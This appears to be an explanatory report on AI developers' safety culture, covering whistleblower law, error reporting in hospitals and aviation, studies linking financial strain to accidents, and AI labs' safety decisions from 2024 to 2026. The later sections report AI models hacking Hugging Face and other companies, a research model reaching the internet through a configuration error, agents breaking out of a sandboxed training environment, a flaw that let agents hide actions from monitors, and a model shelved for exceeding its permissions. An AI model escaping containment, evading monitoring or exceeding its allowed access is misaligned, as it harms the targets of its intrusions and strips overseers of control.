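After Piper's article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and removed the clause from its exit papers. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

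In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave too little protection because those laws mainly cover people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI involved no illegal conduct.

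### Whistleblower laws and company lawyers

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has filled part of that gap. It forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager able to fix the problem, about a serious danger. It also requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to keep anyone who uses it informed.

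The law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only when the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An engineer who sees a model break into one firm's server might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law might still protect her, because breaking into servers is usually a crime, but she would need legal advice to know that.

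Anthropic's listing probably strengthened its employees' position. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If an engineer believed the prospectus misdescribed a known flaw in a model, she could report it to the securities regulator. That law wouldn't protect her if the company had described the flaw accurately and released the model anyway.

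A company can also discourage reports without threatening anybody. For example, it might require staff to send written safety concerns to the legal department first. This rule has benefits, since a lawyer can correct a careless accusation and spot a duty to notify someone. In the US, messages asking a lawyer for legal advice are also usually confidential, which can make people more willing to be frank. But the lawyer's job is to protect the company, so the lawyer may advise showing the message to fewer people. The engineers building the next model may then never hear about the concern.

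### Hospitals where better teams reported more errors

An organisation that discourages reports can end up with an impressive safety record. Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, came across a version of this problem in her study of drug errors, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which compares eight units in two hospitals. Investigators counted the errors that came to light over about six months, and staff answered a survey about their managers and colleagues. Edmondson expected the better-led teams to have fewer errors, but the investigators counted more in those teams.

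She suspected that these teams were simply more willing to talk about mistakes. To check, a research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results visited the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Nurses in the open units treated mistakes as something to discuss and learn from, while those in the least open units expected blame.

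If one team makes 20 errors and reports 15 of them, while another makes 40 and reports five, the first looks three times as dangerous although it makes half as many errors. Edmondson's study shows that a count of reported errors reflects honesty and attention as well as safety. It doesn't prove that the open units made fewer errors, because nobody knew how many went undetected, and eight units is a small sample.

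If one system card describes twelve failures and another describes two, the first model may be worse, or its developer may have looked harder. A more informative measure would be how many of a model's serious flaws its developer found before outsiders did. A company that fears blame would tend to do badly on that measure, even if it had long approval procedures and published few incidents.

Long approval procedures can themselves keep a warning from the people who need it. If a concern has to pass through five managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top only about a third of the time. This can happen even when every manager acts reasonably, since each may judge that one concern in five is too minor to pass on.

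### Protected reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood the approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same airport. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. NASA staff can phone a pilot for details but remove names before sharing a report. The system has received more than two million reports.

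A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way, though the FAA may still record it. This is close to the last row of the table above, where the government keeps the fine but waives it for those who report.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI and describe it as anonymous. NASA's system is confidential rather than anonymous, which lets analysts ask the pilot questions. The source of a report about AI would be harder to protect than a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so removing the name and flight number hides who made a mistake. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an account of an unusual failure might identify both the company and the engineer. It might also reveal trade secrets.

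### When warning signs become normal

Organisations can ignore risks for reasons other than fear. People may report a problem openly and then get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a warning sign or a breach of safety rules gradually becomes acceptable because nothing terrible has happened yet. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had documented hot gas damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. After each safe landing, the damage seemed more normal.

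A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last mission. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row.

Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers and name four causes. Pressure to release products puts the burden of proof on people who want to wait. Past success gives false assurance. Information fails to pass between departments. Outside inspectors lose their independence, as they did when Boeing employees carried out much of the regulator's safety work on the 737 MAX. They argue that AI developers now face all four at once.

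At an AI developer, the process might begin with a model that breaks into a server in one test run out of 10,000. The testers report it, nobody is harmed, and the company releases the model. When the next version does it once in 5,000 runs, the testers compare that rate with the previous version's and describe the break-ins as a known behaviour that has become slightly more common. The company has now accepted twice the risk, even though everyone has been honest and followed the rules.

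The historical cases support this account better than the evidence from AI does. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, so their examples can't show how many organisations drift in this way without an accident. For AI developers they rely mostly on published documents and statements by people who left, and they concede that "consistency is not proof". Companies that were learning might also have had the same resignations and rewritten their safety rules. The paper suggests checking what prompts a developer to change its rules. A developer that revises them after new safety findings is probably learning, while one that loosens them after a rival's release is probably drifting. Barkett and colleagues have not yet carried out this test.

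The paper also gives a reason to doubt that fear is the main problem. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers argued against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. Protection from punishment would not have changed that decision. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to pass those objections to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. They also want the people who can halt a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. Fear and habit can still reinforce each other, since it is harder to object to something that colleagues have already accepted five times.

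### Does protection excuse negligence?

Critics of protected reporting fear that it lets careless people escape punishment. If a developer could avoid every penalty by filing a report, it might release a dangerous model and report it afterward, leaving the people it harmed with nothing more than an honest explanation. It might even spend less on testing, because filing a report would cost less than preventing an accident.

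Supporters reply that a well-designed system protects people who make honest mistakes, such as a pilot who mishears an instruction, but not people who act recklessly, such as a pilot who flies drunk. The aviation waiver does not apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. Victims can still sue.

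This line is harder to draw for AI. Aviation has detailed rules and decades of practice to show what a competent pilot would do. Nobody has settled how many test runs a developer should do before releasing an AI agent, or what failure rate is acceptable, so a company could present almost any shortcut as an honest misjudgement. Pilots also usually make their mistakes in seconds, while a company may discuss a release for weeks and choose to go ahead for commercial reasons.

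Protection for people who report mistakes doesn't have to extend to those who decide what to do about them. An engineer who admits that she misread a test result needs to know that she will keep her job and her shares. An executive who reads her correction and releases the model anyway has made a deliberate choice.

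## What other industries show about financial strain and safety

AI developers have had few severe accidents, and nobody counts them consistently, so it is hard to test directly whether money troubles make developers careless. American factories, mines and airlines have reported injuries and crashes to the government for decades. Economists have matched those records with company accounts, and most of their studies find more accidents at companies that are short of money or close to a financial target. The effects are usually modest, and some results show the opposite.

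### Debt and injuries

The most thorough study is by Cohn and Wardlaw, who matched injury records from a yearly US government survey with the accounts of the listed companies that owned the workplaces. Their data cover 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009, excluding financial firms and regulated utilities. Employers in the survey must log every injury that needs more than first aid. On average there were about 4.1 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a little under a third of them kept the worker at home for at least a day.

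When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, or about one extra injury for every 430 workers. The added risk to any one worker is small, but the effect is larger than earlier estimates of how much a union, or a safety inspection with a fine, reduces injuries. Injuries that led to time off work rose by 6.5%.

Firms with big machines may have both more injuries and more debt, because the machines can injure people and also make good security for loans. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years, after allowing for changes that affected its whole industry or state. This comparison could include only the 7,918 workplaces that the survey had covered more than once. The researchers also found that injuries rose after debt did, for at least two years, and had no link to the firm's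 later borrowing. This makes it less likely that the cost of the injuries caused the debt.

One result fits less well with the view that financial strain makes workplaces less safe. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries than other firms, but the link disappeared when each workplace was compared with itself over time. On this evidence, firms did not become more dangerous when their cash fell. Cohn and Wardlaw also warn against treating their debt result as strong evidence of causation.

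### Three sudden changes in cash

To better isolate the effect of cash on injuries, the researchers studied three events that gave some firms more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injury rates changed in the two groups.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
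|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when both workplaces in a pair come from the same industry |
| Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008 | Those of firms with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently |
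| Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 firms |

The percentages in the table are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a firm's assets, much more than these events delivered. The tax holiday let the average affected firm bring home perhaps 4% of its assets, and injuries fell by about 2.4% compared with the other group, which the table scales up to 8.7%. The figure for the credit crisis may also be too high, because the coefficient in Cohn and Wardlaw's text implies about 9%.

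Together, the three events are reasonable evidence that cash affects safety at ordinary industrial firms, though none would be convincing alone. Whether one event affected a firm was almost unrelated to whether another did, so a rival explanation would have to explain all three results. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was also stronger at firms with more debt. The evidence is weaker for serious injuries, which were too rare for some of the tests to detect a change.

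Another working paper casts doubt on whether extra money improves safety as much as a shortage harms it. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examines 13 increases and 20 cuts in US states' corporate taxes between 2002 and 2011. In the year after an increase, injuries rose by 6% compared with workplaces in states that didn't change their taxes, and by 9.4% compared with workplaces just across the state border. Tax cuts made no difference. If that is right, firms cut safety when they lose money but may spend extra money on something else. However, a 6% rise in injuries seems large for an average tax increase of only 0.8 percentage points. States may also change other policies when they raise taxes.

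An older study contradicts the main finding. Filer and Golbe (2003) looked at 13 US industries and found that indebted firms with low profit margins had safer workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that Filer and Golbe did not compare each workplace with itself over time, and that they measured safety by the violations inspectors found rather than by injuries. A firm that cuts training may injure more people without breaking a rule that an inspector would notice. The newer study is better evidence, but the disagreement shows that results can depend heavily on whether researchers count injuries or violations.

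### Pressure to meet a profit forecast

Financial pressure can also affect companies in no danger of running out of money. Analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and missing a forecast even slightly can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's shares once fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent a share, according to Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

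*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at firms that met analysts' earnings forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, than at firms that missed them or beat them by more. Earlier research had found that firms that only just met forecasts had often taken steps to raise their reported earnings. The paper used injury records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or narrowly beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After allowing for other differences between firms, the injury rate was about 12% higher at firms that met or narrowly beat forecasts.

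At firms that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where each worker produced more and where the company had cut spending it could easily postpone. This is consistent with rushed work and cancelled training. But companies don't report what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used general overheads as a stand-in. The study was also observational, so firms that met their forecasts may have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture. Firms that narrowly missed were presumably under the same pressure, so the injuries may come more from what managers do to reach a target than from the pressure itself.

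The link was weaker where injuries cost the company more. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower where workers' compensation insurance was expensive, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Firms that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, perhaps because agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records.

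### Lenders and new owners

A loan contract often requires the borrower to keep its net worth, or another figure from its accounts, above a fixed level. If the figure falls even slightly short, the lender can demand early repayment and use that threat to influence how the company is run. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) examines how falling short affects employee safety, using data on 2,049 US firms between 2000 and 2017. Firms just above and just below the limit should be much alike, so a sudden difference in safety at the limit suggests that the lender's new power caused it.

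In one working paper, accidents rose by 22% and safety penalties by 83% in the year after a firm broke its loan terms. The rise in accidents appeared only at firms with heavy debts or no credit rating, and it was smaller where unions were strong. The paper's main weakness is that it counts enforcement actions by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, as accidents. Inspectors may act on a complaint as well as an injury. Firms that break loan terms often lay people off, and resentful workers may complain more, so the true rise in injuries could be smaller than 22%.

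Private-equity buyouts seem to have the opposite effect. A private-equity firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell it at a profit some years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched injury records to 244 listed US companies bought between 1997 and 2007. It compared the four years before each purchase with the four years after, using workplaces of similar size in the same industry as a control group. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15%.

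Injuries fell after the buyouts, although debt alone should have raised them. They fell less where the buyers had borrowed more, so debt probably still did some harm, but other changes outweighed it. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the core business. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, and more at listed companies than at those already privately owned. No longer having to meet profit forecasts may therefore have helped, though Cohn and colleagues call that speculative.

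The buyers did not choose companies at random and may have picked those they already knew how to improve. The companies might also have reported a smaller share of their injuries, but this is less likely because surprise inspections found fewer violations after the buyouts.

US coal mines also became less safe under listed companies, according to *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022), mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline in safety was also concentrated where the previous private owner had stronger local ties. Coal mining is unusually dangerous, so the effect may differ in size in other industries.

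Investors can evidently improve or worsen safety. A lender worried about next month's repayment wants cash quickly, while a buyer who plans to sell the company in five years has a reason to fix what the next buyer will inspect. In the buyout study, the companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to go public again later.

### Airline profits and crashes

Airline crashes resemble severe AI accidents more closely than factory injuries do, because crashes are rare and mainly harm people outside the company. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data from 1957 to 1986 to compare the profit margins of 35 large US airlines with their accidents a year later. Rose defined an accident as an event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

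Rose found that, among airlines, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant one fewer accident in every four million flights. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it can't simply reflect good managers running airlines that are both profitable and safe. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that regulators may have left them less freedom to cut safety spending.

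Rose's data covered about 980 accidents over 30 years, but her main result still narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. She therefore also studied incidents, which are hazards that end without serious harm and were about 30 times as common as accidents. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits went with more reported incidents at large ones.

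That second result may reflect how honestly airlines report incidents more than how safely they fly. Airlines can leave an incident unreported, but they cannot easily hide a crash. International flights had about 35% more accidents than domestic ones, yet airlines reported only 1% to 5% as many incidents on them as Rose's model would predict for domestic flights. She thinks this is at least partly because the regulator was less able to observe events abroad.

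BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Like the work on profit forecasts, this suggests that the risk is greatest when a target is just within reach, which complicates the idea that poorer airlines are less safe.

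### Columbia and NASA's budget

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and attributed some of the problems to funding.

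The end of the Cold War removed the main political reason for human space flight, and NASA could not get budget increases in the 1990s. Over about a decade the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overspending on the International Space Station. The workforce also shrank by 40%, according to Warwick, who covered the findings for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. NASA handed some of the work, including part of the safety oversight, to contractors.

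The agency kept to its launch schedule rather than reducing its plans to match. By *Columbia*'s last flight, managers were under intense pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the space station, by a date the board called "artificial".

NASA also put off safety upgrades to the space shuttle because the White House, Congress and NASA could not settle how long it would fly before being replaced. An expensive upgrade is hard to justify for a vehicle that may retire in a few years. A larger budget might not have solved this, because NASA still would not have known how long the shuttle would fly.

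The board was cautious about blaming the budget, writing that the causes lay "in part" in this political environment. Its summary, as quoted by Spaceflight Now, describes the accident as "likely related in some degree" to NASA's budgets, history and culture. We can't test whether *Columbia* would have survived if NASA had had more money in the 1990s. Some of the same faults, including a silent safety programme and a tolerance of abnormal results, had also contributed to the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, before these cuts. The cuts therefore can't have created those faults, though they may have made them worse or helped them return. The clearest lesson is the risk of keeping the same schedule with fewer people.

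In September 2001, less than a year and a half before the *Columbia* accident, a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The shuttle had not had a fatal accident since *Challenger*, so there was no reason in its record to doubt him.

### Applying the findings to AI

Severe AI accidents are even harder to study than shuttle losses, since there is no agreed list of them. Suppose a study like those above compared two equally large groups of AI developers, one short of money and one not. By a rough calculation, the study would need about 2,400 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in accidents between the groups. Even if a shortage of money doubled the accident rate, the study would need about 75. The AI industry has had far fewer comparable severe accidents than that. A study that found no effect would therefore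 be very weak evidence that none exists, and none of the percentages from factories or airlines can be applied to AI.

Counting milder failures instead would bring back the problem with airline incidents and hospital errors, where organizations that report honestly look worse than those that don't. Employers in the injury survey at least share a legal definition of what they must log.

The effect of financial strain on safety also depends on who gets hurt. An injured worker costs the employer money through lost production and higher wages for risky jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, though they say to take the figure "with a grain of salt". The firms they studied seem to have let safety decline despite that cost. Harm to strangers may cost an AI developer nothing, so it would have even less financial reason to protect its safety work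 from cuts. However, a developer that already spent little on protecting strangers has less to cut.

Pollution studies suggest that financial pressure on a company harms outsiders as well as its own staff. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which US firms released 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to missing or just meeting their earnings forecasts than in quarters when earnings were far from the forecast. The earlier studies of spills and bankruptcies found similar harm from firms short of cash. However, pollution is much more frequent than severe AI accidents.

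The finding about targets applies best to the largest developers. Most of the companies that just met their forecasts were probably not close to failure, and neither is Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic is now a listed company, so analysts will be forecasting its earnings. If a release date affects whether it meets a forecast, testing could come under the same kind of pressure as training at a factory. Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders, which may help them resist that pressure. Managers at some companies in these studies could also outvote other shareholders, but the averages don't show whether this made any difference.

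For start-ups, the evidence on cash is more relevant. Managers short of money seem to cut spending that nobody tracks, whether the cuts end up harming employees or strangers. Rose's stronger results for smaller airlines support this. Her weaker results for large airlines are less reassuring about Google's AI teams than they look, because those airlines had a strict regulator and AI developers have no close equivalent.

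The results on debt apply least well to AI developers, because most of them raise money by selling shares. Long-term compute commitments are fixed obligations, like debt, but we can only guess whether they affect safety in the same way.

AI developers can't count on the conditions that softened the effect of financial strain on safety in factories. Insurance premiums and government contracts protected workers because someone counted the injuries and could make the company pay for them. Few outsiders can do the same for harms from AI. In the best-known attempt to use a government contract as leverage over an AI developer, its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon sought to remove limits on a model's use.

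### What a similar study of AI developers would need

Because accidents are too rare, researchers would have to study precautions. They would need records like these from each developer:

- The date each model finished training, how long each safety test took, which planned tests the company shortened or dropped, and the release date.
- The number of people and the amount of computing devoted to safety work each month.
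- Serious flaws found after release, whether the developer or an outsider found them, and how much customers had used the model by then.
- Monthly cash, payments due, and the dates of funding talks and financial targets.

Researchers could then look for an event that changed funding for some developers but not others. The fall in technology shares on 5 November 2026 is a candidate, because it was a much greater threat to companies about to raise money than to Google's AI teams. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers seeking money tested each model for an average of 40 days before the fall and 30 days afterward, while Google went from 40 days to 37. Google's three-day drop would be a rough measure of whatever affected all developers, such as faster testing tools. The remaining seven days of the other developers' ten-day drop would be the estimated effect of uncertain funding.

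The seven-day figure could still be misleading, because a rival's new model might have come out in the same month and hurried some companies more than others. Shorter tests are also not always worse, and a more capable model may need longer ones. There are also very few developers to compare. If ten of them each released six models a year, researchers would have 60 releases a year to study, and releases from the same company would have a lot in common, so only a large effect would show up clearly.

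Developers are unlikely to publish such records voluntarily. The US injury survey offers a partial model. Employers must supply figures for each workplace, and the government lets researchers publish averages without identifying anyone. That works with thousands of factories, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so even an average could reveal one company's figures. A public body might have to keep the detailed figures confidential and do the analysis itself.

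## What AI developers did with safety work as their finances changed

Outsiders have no detailed testing records, but they can roughly test the first two views against the companies' public decisions since 2024. If a shortage of money causes carelessness, we would expect developers to weaken safety work when funding is low or uncertain. If rivalry causes it, we would expect them to weaken safety work when a competitor threatens to overtake them, and to pause mainly when they are ahead or their rivals pause too.

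### The main decisions since 2024

The last column of the table gives the direction of each decision. It doesn't indicate whether the company was safe overall.

| Date | Decision | Developer's finances | Pressure from rivals | Reason the developer gave | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands its Superalignment team | Heavy losses, eager investors | Google about to present new models | Other teams will take on the work | Weaker |
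| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team | $6.6bn raised three weeks earlier | Several close competitors | Other teams will take on the work | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Up to $40bn announced two weeks earlier | Part of the rule itself | A rival's release could change the overall risk | Weaker |
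| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | $30bn raised that month | Strong, by its own account | Stopping alone would not help | Weaker, but with more reporting |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | $122bn round in March, continuing losses | Strong competition from Claude | Its agents hacked Hugging Face | Stronger |
| August 2026 | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Over $130bn in cash and investments | OpenAI preparing GPT-6 Astra | Need for better alignment and security | Mostly stronger |
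| September 2026 | Meta delays a Muse model | Profitable parent company | Strong competition from OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety and security concerns | Stronger |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Seeking up to $30bn | Claude Opus 5.5 about to appear | A research model reached the internet | Stronger |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Preparing to list | GPT-6 Astra's success | Its call for a slowdown concerned later models | No clear change |
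| 28 September 2026 | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Seeking up to $30bn | Claude Opus 5.5 | The model went beyond what it was allowed to do | Stronger |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Formal marketing of its shares starts the next day | OpenAI's next models on the way | Better at coding, finance and science | No clear change |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay | $91.6bn raised that month | Leads of a few months | A higher standard of safety | Stronger |

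Three of the four decisions that weakened safety work came within about three weeks of a large funding round. This timing is only weak evidence against the idea that funding makes developers more patient, because OpenAI and Anthropic raise money so often that almost any decision falls close to a round, and a company may plan a change for months before announcing it. The table also leaves out anything that stayed private, such as a manager cutting a test short.

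### OpenAI's safety teams and the 20% pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had already secured. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing capacity. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

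OpenAI's 20% pledge applied only to the computing capacity it had in 2023. If its total capacity later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

OpenAI was losing money and chips were hard to get, but it still found chips for its products, which weakens the case for blaming scarcity. That same week it launched GPT-4o, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

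The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas some testers had months with GPT-4. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. The report is some of the best evidence for the rivalry view because it directly concerns testing time, which apparently got shorter even though OpenAI had far more money in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4. However, the account comes mostly from unnamed sources.

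OpenAI disbanded two more teams. The AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its head left. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up a team of six or seven people who worked on the company's mission, and called this a routine reorganisation. Employees can carry on the same work elsewhere in a company, so these changes are weaker evidence than the missing chips.

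### Looser safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

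Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new funding less than two weeks earlier, so a shortage of money can't explain the change. Its stated reason is almost exactly what the rivalry view predicts, and the new rule makes caution depend on the size of the company's lead, as it does for the stronger team in the race model. The new version makes a weaker promise, but it also gives outsiders more information by requiring Anthropic to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on the same day, but no good evidence connects the two events.

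OpenAI's April 2025 change follows similar reasoning. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment.

xAI's case is harder to assign to either view. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI's draft framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI was spending heavily at the time, but it had also just raised about $10 billion and was trying to catch up with larger rivals.

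### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI said it had stopped some of this training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

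The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it moved training and testing into what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", and told teams of AI agents to try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems that let them move between machines and reach the live internet.

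OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws and had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out more difficult routes. In an earlier review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI made real improvements in eleven days, but it is much less clear whether that was enough time to ensure safety.

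A simple version of the shortage view would not have predicted this pause or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held that model back over safety concerns its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It did so while losing money and trying to raise more, when releasing a better model should have been tempting. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

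A financial explanation is still possible. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident could have frightened investors more than a delay, so a company that needed their money had a reason to be careful. That would support the view that markets reward care. OpenAI also had a strong model on sale and kept developing new ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that in November the company published a measure of its training progress that covered models up to GPT-6.2 and a further internal model.

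OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing this measure showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. He hoped it would help developers agree on safety standards and future pacing. A company that cared only about winning would probably have kept the figures to itself, though a leading company loses less by sharing them if it expects rivals to accept the same limits.

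### Google and Meta

If money determines how patient developers are, those with wealthy parent companies should be the most patient. Meta delayed a Muse model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Muse had hacked another company during a test that summer, which may explain Meta's caution better than its profits do.

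In September Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google does not appear to have announced a training pause like OpenAI's, but it restricted initial access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September. There is no public evidence that the parent company's wealth made Google's teams more willing to pause training.

### Anthropic around its listing

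Anthropic's listing is one case in which a developer might have tested less before a share sale than after it. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began formally marketing its shares the next day. A good new model helps to sell shares, so Anthropic may have had a reason to rush the release. But it releases models so often that one was likely to appear near the sale anyway, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic shortened its tests.

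On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei compared AI development to driving. He told CNBC that Anthropic used to drive at 60 miles per hour and could now drive at 200, but perhaps should drive at only 90 and spend time working out how to do that safely (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). METR had recently estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, which would be 120 miles per hour in Amodei's comparison. METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) corresponds to about 78 to 180 miles per hour, which includes the 90 he suggested.

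Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's framework and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though other readers might interpret the threshold differently.

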